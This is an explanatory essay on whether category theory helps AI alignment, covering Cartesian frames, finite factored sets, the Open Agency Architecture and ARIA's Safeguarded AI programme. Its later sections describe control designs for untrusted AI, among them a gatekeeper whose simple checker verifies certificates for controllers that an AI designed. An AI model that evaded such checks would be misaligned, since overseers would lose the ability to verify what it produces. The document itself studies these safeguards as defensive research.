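# Category theory as a foundation for AI alignment: what it promises and what it has delivered

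## What category theory is and what it is meant to do for AI safety

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies things through their relations to one another. It began in 1945 as an attempt to make the relationships between mathematical objects precise, and for decades mostly mathematicians used it. A newer field, applied category theory, uses it to describe databases, quantum processes, disease outbreaks and other things outside pure mathematics. Wolchover (2026) reports in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* that more than a hundred mathematicians have taken up applied category theory since 2011. The field has a journal, an annual conference and a research centre, the Topos Institute in Berkeley, California.

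Some category theorists have turned to AI safety. The field includes AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to, as well as checks and safeguards for systems whose aims nobody can be sure of. Supporters think category theory could provide a language for describing agents, modelling the world and combining safety proofs. Skeptics think it restates known ideas in harder notation without making progress on the difficult parts of alignment.

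### Boxes and wires

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, called morphisms. A morphism $f$ from $A$ to $B$ and a morphism $g$ from $B$ to $C$ have a composite $f ; g$ from $A$ to $C$. Every object has an identity morphism, and composing any morphism with an identity gives back the same morphism. Composition is also associative, meaning that $(f ; g) ; h = f ; (g ; h)$. This is the full definition given in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018), a textbook of applied category theory.

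One of their examples is the signal flow graph, which engineers draw to show what a device does to the signals that pass through it. The objects are whole numbers, which count wires, and a morphism from 2 to 1 is any diagram with two wires going in on the left and one coming out on the right. Composing two diagrams means plugging the outputs of one into the inputs of the next, which works only if the counts agree. These counts give every diagram a type, and the types rule out some invalid compositions before anyone computes anything. The main boxes in the diagrams copy a signal, add two signals, or multiply a signal by a fixed number.

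Copying a signal $x$, multiplying one copy by 5 and the other by 2, and adding the results gives $7x$.

On a whiteboard this is a sketch. As a morphism it is something one can calculate with, and the tool for that is a functor: a translation from one category to another that sends objects to objects and morphisms to morphisms, and that preserves identities and composition, so that $F(f ; g) = F(f) ; F(g)$. Fong and Spivak define a functor from signal flow graphs to matrices. Copying becomes a row, the two multiplications side by side become a two-by-two matrix, adding becomes a column, and plugging diagrams together becomes matrix multiplication:

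$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}7\end{pmatrix}$$

Placing boxes side by side requires a monoidal category, which has a little more structure than a bare category. To translate a big diagram, one can cut it up, translate the pieces and multiply the results, which Fong and Spivak note is much faster than tracing every path a signal might take. This relies on compositionality, the property that facts about the whole follow from facts about the parts and how they connect.

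A person or a program can also check whether two signal flow graphs have the same matrix without computing either matrix. Fong and Spivak list a few rules for redrawing the graphs, and two graphs have the same matrix exactly when the rules can turn one into the other. Applying the rules one at a time reduces the branching diagram above to a single box that multiplies by 7.

But an engineer who had never heard of functors could have multiplied those three matrices, or just added 5 and 2. Much of the skepticism about using category theory for AI safety starts from this observation.

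### What people hope for

Category theory appeals to people who work on the theory of agents because it offers a language for describing an agent without first deciding where it stops and the rest of the world begins. Textbook models of a decision-maker usually start by drawing that boundary, but a company, or an AI system running as thousands of copies, has no obvious one. Category theorists are used to identifying a thing by how it relates to other things. Tom Leinster's example, in Wolchover's article, is the black king in chess, which could be a saltshaker as long as it moves and captures like a king. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are an attempt to treat agency the same way, and they describe one world from the standpoint of many possible agents.

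This hope was aired most publicly in May 2021, when the Topos Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI risk, held an online summit for their communities, spread over three weeks. According to *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, by the summit's recorder, Hirsh, the premise was that agency, intelligence and control still lacked good mathematical abstractions. John Baez, a mathematical physicist and one of the founders of applied category theory, lectured on open systems. He suggested that intelligences and organisms are more like a phone, which keeps receiving and sending information, than a Turing machine, which gets one input at the start and then runs by itself. Sophie Libkind described two ways for systems to interact, by wiring outputs to inputs or by sharing a resource that each of them changes, and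 a single mathematical setting for both. Garrabrant presented a theory of causality in which the way of dividing the world into variables is part of the structure, whereas Judea Pearl's standard theory starts with the variables already given.

Another group wants a common language for models from different sciences. Baez complains that in ordinary modelling software, a program containing the number 35 may not record whether it means 35 dollars, 35 people or 35 doses of a drug. Typed wires would catch confusions between these. More ambitiously, category theorists want to join whole models built by specialists who organise their knowledge differently. Fong and Spivak give the example of an airline with two databases, only one of which separates first-class seats from economy seats. Each layout is a category, a functor connects the two, and one can prove before moving any data that it will fit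 the new layout. In AI safety, the models would describe systems such as power grids, which an AI system might one day help to run. The British government is paying for work of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme.

Category theory is also meant to help with proof. A large system usually can't be tested in every situation it could meet, so it would help to prove things about its parts and combine the results. Fong and Spivak give the example of an autonomous vehicle that has to keep a safe distance from other objects. The sensor's reading stays within 5 centimetres of the true distance. The controller reacts within one second when the reading is too small. The motor, when signalled to go, makes the distance grow with at least a certain acceleration. Together, these mean that the controller has to act early, since the true distance may be 5 centimetres shorter than the reading, and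 another second may pass before the motor gets its signal. Fong and Spivak construct a category whose objects are behaviours over time, with its own logic in which such reasoning becomes formal proof. Engineers already do something similar without categories, called assume-guarantee reasoning.

### The skeptics' case

Much of the doubt about category theory comes from people who know it well, and most of it is not about alignment. In May 2026 Cook, in *The mythology of category theory*, quoted a post by Qiaochu Yuan, who granted that the theory streamlines some proofs and called the larger claims "mostly wishful thinking and projection". Cook had been wary for years. Back in 2019, in *Category theory for data science*, he repeated Colin McLarty's joke that Jean-Pierre Serre invented some concise tools which Alexander Grothendieck and his coworkers then simplified into thousands of pages.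 (Cook conceded that Grothendieck put the thousands of pages to good use.)

One complaint about category theory is that it only redescribes what people already know. Matteo Capucci, a category theorist who works on Safeguarded AI, turned this complaint into a test in November 2023, in a debate that Nicodemus (2023) opened under the title *Category theory is just a language*. Capucci wrote that a better language has to let people say things that nobody has said before and that interest speakers of the old language. He thought little applied work, including his own, clearly did both, though he said he was playing devil's advocate. Morgan Rogers replied that a real skeptic would demand exactly those two things.

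In *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?* (2025), a student posting as Pierre R passed on a professor's question about whether any non-trivial result about neural networks or algorithms depends on theorems from category theory. James Deikun replied that there were probably none of importance. He added that hardly any theory applies to the AI used in practice, which makes the absence weak evidence against category theory in particular. *A Compositional Philosophy of Science for Agent Foundations*, an essay closer to alignment, is by a researcher who likes the categorical way of connecting fields and uses its diagrams without most of the rigour. The researcher still warns against generalising without a specific problem to solve, and suspects that highly skilled mathematicians mainly use category theory to do more advanced mathematics.

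Even if category theory is a good language for alignment, it may be the wrong thing to work on if the hard part is finding out what is true of the world, what people want and what a trained network computes. In the vehicle example, somebody has to establish the figure of 5 centimetres, and careful wiring won't supply it. Fong and Spivak acknowledge that, at any given level, the designer takes the properties of the components as given. An engineer can test a distance sensor, but researchers have no comparably short and dependable statement of what a large neural network will do. Cook makes the general version of this objection in a 2026 post, without referring to AI: people expect category theory to deliver specific outputs without specific inputs.

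At the 2021 summit, Hirsh noticed a pattern in the conversations between lectures. An AI safety researcher would pose a problem, such as how to control an AI system, and someone, often a category theorist, would question the concept itself, asking for example whether a thermostat controls the room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathized with the category theorists, which gives some weight to his admission that in most of these conversations he did not hear them go on to offer tools. He was still hopeful, and drew a comparison with Russell's paradox, which arose because mathematicians assumed that any description defines a set. They resolved it by replacing that assumption with explicit rules for building sets, and Hirsh thought "control" and "truth" might need the same treatment. This was a guess about future work, and he proposed another summit to find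 out whether any of the abstractions were suited to the job.

The last complaint is that the approach takes a lot of work before it brings any benefit. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who also works on Safeguarded AI, told Wolchover in March 2026 that this is a problem when category theorists offer to rebuild someone's model on better principles, because the modeller asks how long it will take. Climate scientists have so far had little use for the approach, partly because their existing models work well enough, even though they are patched together. In the 2023 debate, Rogers said that the groundwork for a categorical approach to a new area of mathematics takes more than a PhD thesis, and that there is a real chance the work stalls if nothing convincing has come out by then. Capucci mentioned the burden on outsiders, who may prefer one sentence in the old language to pages in the new one. The slow start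 makes the approach even harder to promote in a field like AI safety, where many researchers think time is short.

### What would count as evidence

The usual reply is that two languages can express the same things but differ enormously in what they make easy. In the 2023 debate, Evan Washington pointed out that very different programming languages can compute the same functions, yet nobody writes everything in machine code. Baez made the same point by noting that people can swim the English Channel but still had reason to build boats and a tunnel. He also argued that some general theorems cannot be stated without categories. When Capucci objected that this was a point about pure category theory, Baez replied that applied category theory mostly produces tools, such as software for combining epidemic models. The post *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) gives a similar rationale for using category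 theory in AI safety, namely that software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify formally.

That is a fair reply, but it could be used to defend any notation. Three kinds of evidence seem worth looking for to tell whether a notation is useful or ornamental. The first is a new result that specialists wanted, which is roughly Capucci's test. The second is a saving of work. Fong and Spivak mention conjectures in control theory that researchers had already settled with elaborate matrix algebra and that are easy to prove with the diagrams. Those proofs added no new facts about control systems, but it is still useful to have shorter ones. The third is a decision changed by the categorical analysis, such as an engineer building something differently or a company holding back a system.

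It can be hard to tell how much category theory contributed to a result, though. Cook's *Applied category theory* suggests that categorical thinking may be more useful than the theorems, and that once someone has found a pattern, their account of it may no longer include the category theory. If so, some real benefits will go unrecorded. But people could also claim unrecorded benefits when the mathematics contributed nothing, so the fairest comparison is with what a competent person would have done without it.

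### Aligning a system and verifying what it produces

Aligning an AI system means giving it the right aims or dispositions, so that it acts well in situations nobody foresaw. Verifying something the system has produced is a narrower task. This means checking a single object, such as a controller for a power grid, against a specification, a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. The check is relative to a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the environment. If the check succeeds, it produces a certificate that other people can recheck. The certificate's validity does not depend on the motives of the AI system that wrote the controller.

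Category theorists also make this distinction. When a forum user called Moby-Dick (2026) asked about *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, Baez pointed to Safeguarded AI but added that it is not exactly about alignment. He said it aims to let people tell an AI system exactly what they want and check that the system does exactly that. Jonty Male brought up agent foundations, which seeks the right definitions of things like "agent" and "concept" and whose researchers increasingly borrow from applied category theory. Cartesian frames are part of agent foundations, while most of the work on combining models and proofs is part of verification.

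The objection about content therefore applies differently to the two jobs. Verification often doesn't require knowing what a network computes, because only the network's output has to pass the check. It still requires an accurate enough model of the world and a specification that captures what people want. A grid controller can pass every check and still black out a city if the model leaves out a fault that occurs in the real grid.

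## Cartesian frames: Garrabrant's account of agents and their options

In textbook models, a fixed boundary usually separates an agent from its environment. Actions go from the agent to the environment, and observations come back. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, works this way. Real agents are harder to separate from their environment, because they are part of the world they act on and often have parts that act too. In October 2020 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, proposed a more flexible model in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of twelve posts he published over about three weeks.

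Garrabrant objected to the fixed boundary and also to the usual models' assumption that there is only one way to divide the world into variables. A speaker's output, for example, could be described as mouth movements or as words, and he wanted a theory that depended less on that choice. So he kept the division into agent and environment but treated it as one of many possible frames for the same world. In one frame, a football player is the agent and the teammates are part of the environment, while in another the whole team is the agent. He hoped to derive inputs, outputs, time and teamwork from such frames instead of assuming them.

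### Options, weather and worlds

Let $W$ be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over $W$ is a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of ways the environment could be, and $\cdot$ is a function from $A \times E$ to $W$. For an option $a$ and an environment $e$, $a \cdot e$ is the world that results. A finite frame is easy to draw as a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. Game theorists draw similar tables with payoffs in the cells, but a frame contains no information about which world anyone prefers.

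A property of the world is a subset $S$ of $W$, such as the set of worlds in which woolly mammoths exist. Garrabrant defines four things an agent may be able to do with a property:

- It can ensure $S$ if some row lies entirely inside $S$.
- It can prevent $S$ if some row lies entirely outside $S$.
- It controls $S$ if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can observe $S$ if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it also has an option that amounts to "if $S$, do $a_0$; otherwise do $a_1$".

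Formally, the last condition requires an option $a$ such that, for every $e$,

$$a \cdot e \in S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e, \qquad a \cdot e \notin S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e.$$

An agent observes rain if it can make any of its choices depend on whether it rains. This account of observation is unusual in that it involves no sensors or beliefs.

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for a talk that October, worked through three versions of an example. Someone decides whether to take an umbrella ($u$) or not ($n$), and the weather is rain ($r$) or sun ($s$). If the person has to decide without knowing the weather, the frame is

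$$C_1 = \begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \end{array}$$

The person can ensure seven sets of worlds: the two rows, the four sets of three worlds, and $W$ itself. They control only two of these, $\{ur, us\}$ (having an umbrella) and $\{nr, ns\}$ (having none), because they can't prevent the other five. For example, taking the umbrella ensures $\{ur, us, nr\}$, but neither row avoids it. The person also can't observe rain, because that would take an option that leads to $ur$ in rain and $ns$ in sun, and the matrix has no such row.

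Now let the person look outside before deciding. This adds two options, taking the umbrella only if it rains and taking it only if it's sunny:

$$C_2 = \begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \\ u \leftrightarrow r & ur & ns \\ u \leftrightarrow s & nr & us \end{array}$$

The person now controls four sets, one for each row. For instance, they can ensure $\{ur, ns\}$ with the third row and prevent it with the fourth. They can also observe rain, because for any two rows there is a row that matches one of them in the rain column and the other in the sun column. The matrix does not distinguish basic options from policies built out of them, and Garrabrant intended that. One could start from $u$ and $n$ and build the other two rows, but one could just as well start from "match the weather" and "do the opposite" and build "always take the umbrella" out of those.

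In the last version a meteor may hit the earth before the person is born:

$$C_3 = \begin{array}{c|ccc} & r & s & m \\ \hline u & ur & us & m \\ n & nr & ns & m \\ u \leftrightarrow r & ur & ns & m \\ u \leftrightarrow s & nr & us & m \end{array}$$

The person no longer controls anything, because every row contains $m$, so any set they can ensure must include $m$ and any set they can prevent must exclude it. They can still ensure $\{ur, us, m\}$, meaning they have an umbrella unless a meteor strikes. Deleting the meteor column, an operation Garrabrant calls "assuming", restores all four controllable sets. Oddly, the person also counts as observing the meteor, despite never being born in the world where it strikes. Their choice makes no difference in that column, so every conditional policy about the meteor is available by default.

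### Why nobody observes what they control

The best-known theorem about frames is that if $E$ is nonempty, no property is both controllable and observable.

Suppose that $S$ is both controllable and observable, and pick any environment $e$. The agent can ensure $S$, so it has an option $a_1$ with $a_1 \cdot e \in S$. It can also prevent $S$, so it has an option $a_0$ with $a_0 \cdot e \notin S$. Since it can observe $S$, it has an option $a$ that copies $a_0$ when the result is in $S$ and copies $a_1$ when it isn't. If $a \cdot e$ is in $S$, then it equals $a_0 \cdot e$, which is not in $S$. If $a \cdot e$ is not in $S$, then it equals $a_1 \cdot e$, which is in $S$. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such $S$.

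Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who summarised the posts in the Alignment Newsletter, compared the contradiction to the sentence "this sentence is false". The proof requires $E$ to be nonempty because all the conditions hold trivially in a matrix without columns.

Garrabrant uses "observe" to mean only "condition choices on", and an agent can't condition its choices on something those same choices decide. This leads to results that sound wrong at the extremes. If the person in $C_1$ also controlled the weather, so that they simply picked one of the four worlds, they would observe nothing except what is certain or impossible. A bystander with a single option observes everything and controls nothing.

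Garrabrant also saw a hint of time in the theorem, since whatever an agent observes has to be settled before whatever it controls. Shah illustrates this with a chess game in which Alice plays white. In the frame for her whole game, Alice can't observe Bob's first move, because her own first move can't depend on it. If we treat Alice's first move as part of the environment, the frame describes only her remaining decisions, and Bob's first move becomes observable. Repeating this for each of her moves gives a series of frames in which Alice controls less and observes more. This is a small success for Garrabrant, who had set out to derive time from something simpler.

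### The categorical part

Everything so far needs only the matrix. But mathematicians already knew these matrices as Chu spaces, and the Chu spaces over a given $W$ form a category. A morphism from $(A, E, \cdot)$ to $(B, F, \star)$ is a pair of functions that run in opposite directions, $g : A \to B$ and $h : F \to E$, such that

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

for every $a$ in $A$ and $f$ in $F$. In words, $g$ translates the options of one agent into options of the other, $h$ translates the environments back, and either way of working out the result gives the same world. There is a morphism from $C_1$ to $C_2$ that sends $u$ to $u$, $n$ to $n$ and each kind of weather to itself. There is none from $C_2$ to $C_1$. Whatever an agent can ensure, the agent at the far end of a morphism can ensure too, and the person in $C_1$ can't ensure that the umbrella matches the weather. Morphisms therefore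 give a way of comparing agents by strength.

The category comes with several operations on frames. The dual of a frame, written with a star, is the transposed matrix, in which agent and environment have swapped places. The sum $C \oplus D$ gives an agent the options of both $C$ and $D$, and each of its columns specifies one environment from $C$ and one from $D$. The product $C \mathbin{\&} D$ does the same with the roles reversed: the environment can come from either frame, and the agent needs a plan for both. Take a frame in which it always rains and another in which it's always sunny, each with the options $u$ and $n$. Their product is exactly $C_2$, the frame of the person who looks outside first. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a reference list for the posts, includes a definition of observation along these lines. An agent can observe $S$ if its frame is equivalent to a product of two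 frames, one with all its worlds inside $S$ and one with all its worlds outside. (Two frames are equivalent if they match once duplicate rows and columns are gone.)

The tensor $C \otimes D$ describes two agents working as a team. The team's options are pairs $(a, b)$, and its environments are the morphisms from $C$ to the dual of $D$. Each morphism makes each member's option part of the other member's environment, and the equation that defines morphisms guarantees that both end up in the same world.

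In an example of Shah's, Alice and Bob can each press a red button, and the only worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". In Alice's frame Bob is part of the environment, and vice versa. Solving the equation for these two frames leaves exactly two environments for the team. In one, the button goes down only if Alice or Bob presses it. In the other, it goes down whatever they do, as if a third person had also pressed it. Shah explains that the two frames alone can't rule out such a person. If the worlds are also distinguished by who pressed the button, the equation has only one solution, in which there is no third person. Garrabrant also introduced the sub-tensor, a variant of the tensor that allows environments like this to be left out.

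The most categorical idea in the posts is the definition of a subagent. Let $\bot$ be the frame whose agent picks a world. Then $C$ is a subagent of $D$ if every morphism from $C$ to $\bot$ is a composite of a morphism from $C$ to $D$ and one from $D$ to $\bot$. The connection to agents is hard to see here, but an equivalent definition is easier to follow. Under that definition, $C$ is a subagent of $D$ if the agent of $C$ is playing a game whose outcomes are the options of $D$. For example, a footballer is a subagent of the team because the choices of the footballer and the teammates together determine what the team does.

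The definition of subagent covers two relationships, which Garrabrant separates in *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*. An agent that has made a commitment is a subagent of its earlier self, with fewer options, while a member of a team is a subagent of the team, with less refined options. The person in $C_1$, who can't see the weather, is the same by this definition as the person in $C_2$ after promising to ignore it.

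In *Cartesian Frames*, a paper for philosophers, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) prove that every subagent relationship breaks down into two steps, in which the larger agent commits to some of its options and the subagent is a member of the committed team. This is a better reason to group commitment and membership under one concept than the fact that a short formula covers both. A subagent isn't always a smaller agent, though. Suppose Alice leads a team with Bob and can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. Alice is a subagent of the team. But if she commits to deciding for herself, her remaining options are the same as the team's, so the team is also a subagent of Alice.

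### How much of this needs category theory

The umbrella example and the disjointness theorem don't. Nor do commitments and assumptions, which just delete rows and columns. Changing the level of description, one of Garrabrant's main aims, takes little more. In an example from the 2021 paper someone either asks for chocolate or doesn't, and there are four environments, depending on which fruit is available and whether there is any chocolate. If one replaces each snack by how much the person enjoys it, 3 for chocolate and 2 for either fruit, the environments that differed only in the fruit become duplicates, and the four columns shrink to two:

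$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 3 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \simeq \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This operation is a functor, but nobody has to know that to carry it out.

The tensor and the short definition of a subagent do need morphisms, though an author could write out each morphism as two functions and an equation without mentioning categories. Using the category mostly saves work. The proof that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent takes a few lines, because it only requires composing morphisms. Duality also turns every fact about agents into a fact about environments, with no separate proof. These shortcuts help people who already know category theory, but Garrabrant and colleagues put most of the categorical detail in an appendix and left open whether developing it further would make proofs simpler. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant wrote that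 the new perspective seemed important to him, rather than the mathematical structure per se.

### Results about real agents

A skeptic can still object that none of this is about any actual agent. Frames contain no probabilities, goals or predictions about what an agent will do. They also take free choice as basic, so, as Shah pointed out, they don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. Someone first has to decide which part of the world to treat as making choices, and the mathematics allows any part. Shah deliberately used the atmosphere as an example, treating it as "choosing" whether to trap sunlight. For a neural network, someone would have to list the options and the worlds, which is a large part of what alignment researchers don't know how to do.

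Garrabrant chose this design because he wanted to understand what an agent's options are before asking which one it takes. He thought that goals and behaviour could be added later. He modelled his approach on Judea Pearl's work on causality, which derives a diagram of causes from a table of probabilities. In the same way, he wanted to derive control, observation, subagents and time from just a table of choices. Decision theorists also normally take choice as basic, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite Richard Jeffrey's standard definition of an act as something an agent has the power to make true.

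That is a reasonable defence of the order of work. It is less convincing on physics, because Garrabrant criticised the older models for ignoring how agents are part of the physical world. Every frame still separates an agent from its environment, even though people can redraw the line between them as often as they like.

The definitions are also very strict. An agent observes rain only if it has every conditional policy about rain, so a robot that lacks one doesn't observe rain at all. As in the meteor example, adding one column in which the agent breaks down before it can act means it controls nothing. Using probabilities would soften the definitions, and the 2021 paper lists this as future work. The same paper raises questions close to alignment, such as whether a group's members share its values and which members are most important to keep aligned. It doesn't answer them, because frames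 don't represent values.

Shah's verdict was favourable, though he told readers not to expect a result that would let them look at a neural network and find agents in it. He liked being able to compare different boundaries around an agent precisely, and he considered the work on observation real conceptual progress. He judges foundational theory partly by whether someone can explain its key results without difficult notation, and he thought the posts did very well on this test. The exception was the general definition of a subagent, which he found too unintuitive to include in his summary. That definition is the most categorical of the main ones, so his review supports the theory more than its use of category theory.

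### Finite factored sets and later work

Garrabrant himself soon became dissatisfied with frames, and explained why to Filan in a June 2021 podcast interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. A frame starts from a function on $A \times E$, which assumes that the agent's part and the environment's part can vary independently. He wanted to derive that independence too.

The result was the finite factored set. A factorisation of a finite set of worlds is a collection of questions in which every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. For the four umbrella worlds, "Is there an umbrella?" and "Is it raining?" form a factorisation. So do "Is there an umbrella?" and "Does the umbrella match the weather?" Two questions are orthogonal if the factors that determine their answers have no factors in common. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021)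 defined a conditional version of orthogonality and proved that it holds exactly when the corresponding conditional independence holds in every probability distribution on the factored set. This link to statistics, which frames lack, makes it possible to infer from data which variables come earlier in time.

It may also help tell good concepts from bad ones. In the interview, Garrabrant imagined a number that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and an artificial concept, "grue", meaning a green 0 or a blue 1. If number and colour are independent, number and grueness usually aren't, which is a reason to treat colour as the more basic variable. He suspected that individual neurons in a network might be more like grueness than like colour, but he didn't expect anyone to apply his mathematics to networks directly.

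Filan also complained that factored sets could have been category theory. Garrabrant agreed, and said he had worked out much of that version. He left it out because he trusted his taste in category theory less and kept changing things instead of finishing, and because it would have added prerequisites to a theory that has almost none. He did adapt one categorical idea. One definition of a subagent in Cartesian frames says that $C$ is a subagent of $D$ if every morphism from $C$ to $\bot$ passes through $D$. Garrabrant translated this into factored sets, where $C$ is a subagent of $D$ if, once you know $D$'s choices, learning $C$'s choices gives you no more information about the world. He thought the translation might lose something.

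Garrabrant told Filan that he had opinions in both directions on whether any of this work reduces the risk from AI. His best argument that it does was that more practical ideas run into the same confusions. For example, some researchers want to build AI systems that optimise only for the near future, and he found it hard to say what that means without a better account of time and of an agent's boundaries.

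The later work has moved further towards causality. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, offer an alternative to causal graphs that can handle variables at several levels of abstraction, including variables that completely determine others. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that whether something is an agent depends on a reference frame, but does not rigorously define such frames. The forum posts that link to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* run to November 2025, and their titles mostly suggest theoretical topics, such as the boundaries of agents or the nature of counterfactuals. None of the titles mentions a trial on an AI system, though a list of forum links could easily miss one.

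## From the Open Agency Architecture to the Safeguarded AI programme

Garrabrant wanted to understand what agents are. In December 2022 David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a plan for using powerful AI systems without fully understanding them. AI systems would design policies, meaning rules for acting, and people would use a policy only after a computer had proved it safe in an explicit model of the world.

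Davidad meant this as a stopgap. He wanted to end what he called the acute risk period, in which somebody's unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe, and he agreed that humanity would later need a more ambitious solution to alignment.

### The 2022 plan

The plan had four main stages:

1. AI systems write a mathematical world model based on scientific data, and people review it much as programmers review code. Other AI systems help people express what they want in the language of the model. Some of these deliberately look for outcomes that fit the current wording but that people would strongly dislike.
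2. A training process searches for policies that do well by those standards, while a verified simulator looks for ways in which each policy could go wrong.
3. A solver picks a compromise between the interests of different groups. Their representatives read reports on the chosen policy and decide whether to use it.
4. The policy makes high-level decisions for a limited time, perhaps some decades, and hands short tasks to narrower systems.

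The proposal works only if scientists can understand a sufficiently accurate model, if conditions that people can understand are enough to rule out catastrophe, and if computers can check a trained policy against the model in time to be useful. Davidad found all three conditions plausible. He also expected any failure to show up before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explainer by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Gabin Kolly, warns that fully understanding the proposal takes extensive knowledge.

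Category theory appeared mainly in a footnote about uncertainty. An engineer may know that a drain removes between a quarter and a half of the water in a tank each minute without knowing which values in that range are likely. Davidad wanted to represent this kind of ignorance with a set of probability distributions and prove things about every distribution in it. Researchers had invented several versions of this idea that contradicted each other in their details. According to davidad, category theory helped to isolate what the versions had in common, a monad, which here is a rule for chaining uncertain steps so that the result is again a set of distributions. Statisticians had used such sets for decades without category theory, but a large world model chains many uncertain steps, so it matters which version chains properly.

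A small version of the architecture could do without category theory. In May 2023 the AI Objectives Institute published a roadmap of nine projects for trying the architecture on decisions such as dividing up a public budget. Eight relied on language models, existing modelling languages, optimisation software and surveys of experts or the public. The institute called the ninth, the only one to use category theory, a "bonus" that would be needed later for models with more physics.

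That project was about random processes. If a process moves in separate steps, running it for $m$ steps and then for $n$ more is the same as running it for $m + n$ steps:

$$F(m + n) = F(m) ; F(n)$$

This makes the process a functor from numbers of steps to random transitions, and category theorists have a well-developed theory of such processes. The institute wanted to know how much of that theory still holds when time can be any non-negative fraction instead of a whole number. Probability textbooks contain the same equation without functors, so any benefit of using functors would have to come from the rest of the theory.

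### A small checker and an untrusted designer

By 2024 davidad was running a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund risky research. His programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), kept the basic idea but started with smaller jobs, such as balancing a power grid or planning a clinical trial. He argued that existing safety tests give little assurance because they cover a finite set of questions, and a user may still find a problem by asking something the testers didn't.

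In the new workflow, people and AI systems first write the world model and the specification together. The specification might limit the probability that a controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if the controller had done nothing. AI systems then train the controller and search for a certificate showing that it meets the specification. Finally, a program simple enough for people to verify checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI systems that trained the controller and produced the certificate. Davidad called the whole arrangement a gatekeeper.

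A toy example shows how checking can be much easier than searching. Suppose a tank overflows above 60 centimetres. Each minute half the water drains away and then a controller adds 20 centimetres, so a level of $x$ becomes $x/2 + 20$. The certificate could be the number 40. The checker confirms that whenever $x$ is at most 40, $x/2 + 20$ is also at most 40, so a tank that starts at or below 40 never overflows. This covers infinitely many starting levels and all later times, which no finite number of tests could do. For a neural network running a power grid, the certificate would be a far more complicated function, and an AI would search for it.

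Nothing in the tank example needs a category. In a diagram of the programme's methods, davidad assigned category theory to only one part:

| Part of the programme | Main method |
|---|---|
| Theory of models, specifications and certificates | Category theory |
| Software for storing and checking them | Type checking, version control and databases |
| Interface for human users | User-experience design |
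| Group decisions about acceptable risk | Social choice theory |
| Writing models, training controllers and finding certificates | Machine learning |

Davidad wanted a new modelling language because real systems span several sciences. A lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, for example, and vaccine research changes the course of the epidemic. He hoped epidemiologists and grid engineers could use the language to combine their models. Engineers who only want to model one grid can use the tools they already have.

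Some of the open problems were about the language itself. At a workshop in December 2023, participants pointed out that with the monad for uncertainty, swapping two unrelated steps can change the result. This is very inconvenient for programmers, and the participants asked whether there is a version without this problem.

### What ARIA funded, and what it dropped

ARIA committed £59 million to the programme over four years (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). Its first call for theory projects offered £3.5 million, about 6 percent of the total, and funded 22 projects. Judging by the descriptions in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, 11 are mainly category theory, and a twelfth includes some work with string diagrams, the box-and-wire pictures used in category theory. Baez's *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) lists nine of the 11. The other ten projects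 cover subjects such as certificates for random processes and protocols for communication between machines.

In November 2025 most of the theory teams lost their place in the main project, according to Baez's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on the blog Azimuth. Baez was in Edinburgh while the programme's researchers were meeting there, but he was only an onlooker and apologised for any errors. Originally David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK, an offshoot of the Topos Institute, was going to integrate all the teams' formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job. The main project kept Myers's framework for building systems out of smaller parts, software for programming with categorical concepts, and some example applications. The other teams could work on whatever they liked. They seem to have kept their grants, because when davidad later stepped down as director, ARIA said that the tooling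 teams' contracts and funding had not changed.

About a week after Baez's post, ARIA announced a bigger change in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It cancelled the machine-learning track, through which it had planned to give a single non-profit £18 million to develop AI for the modelling and proving. Davidad explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he had expected and would probably soon be able to do much of this work. By then he thought ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. ARIA later also dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems.

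Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director, and davidad became a technical adviser. In a new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million to tooling, which includes the theory work, and made cybersecurity the first application. The programme still bets on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". Ammann argues that electronic circuits, compilers' representations of programs and many scientific models are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so a single language could represent them. The programme's most ambitious aim is to do for uncertain knowledge what Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970 did for databases.

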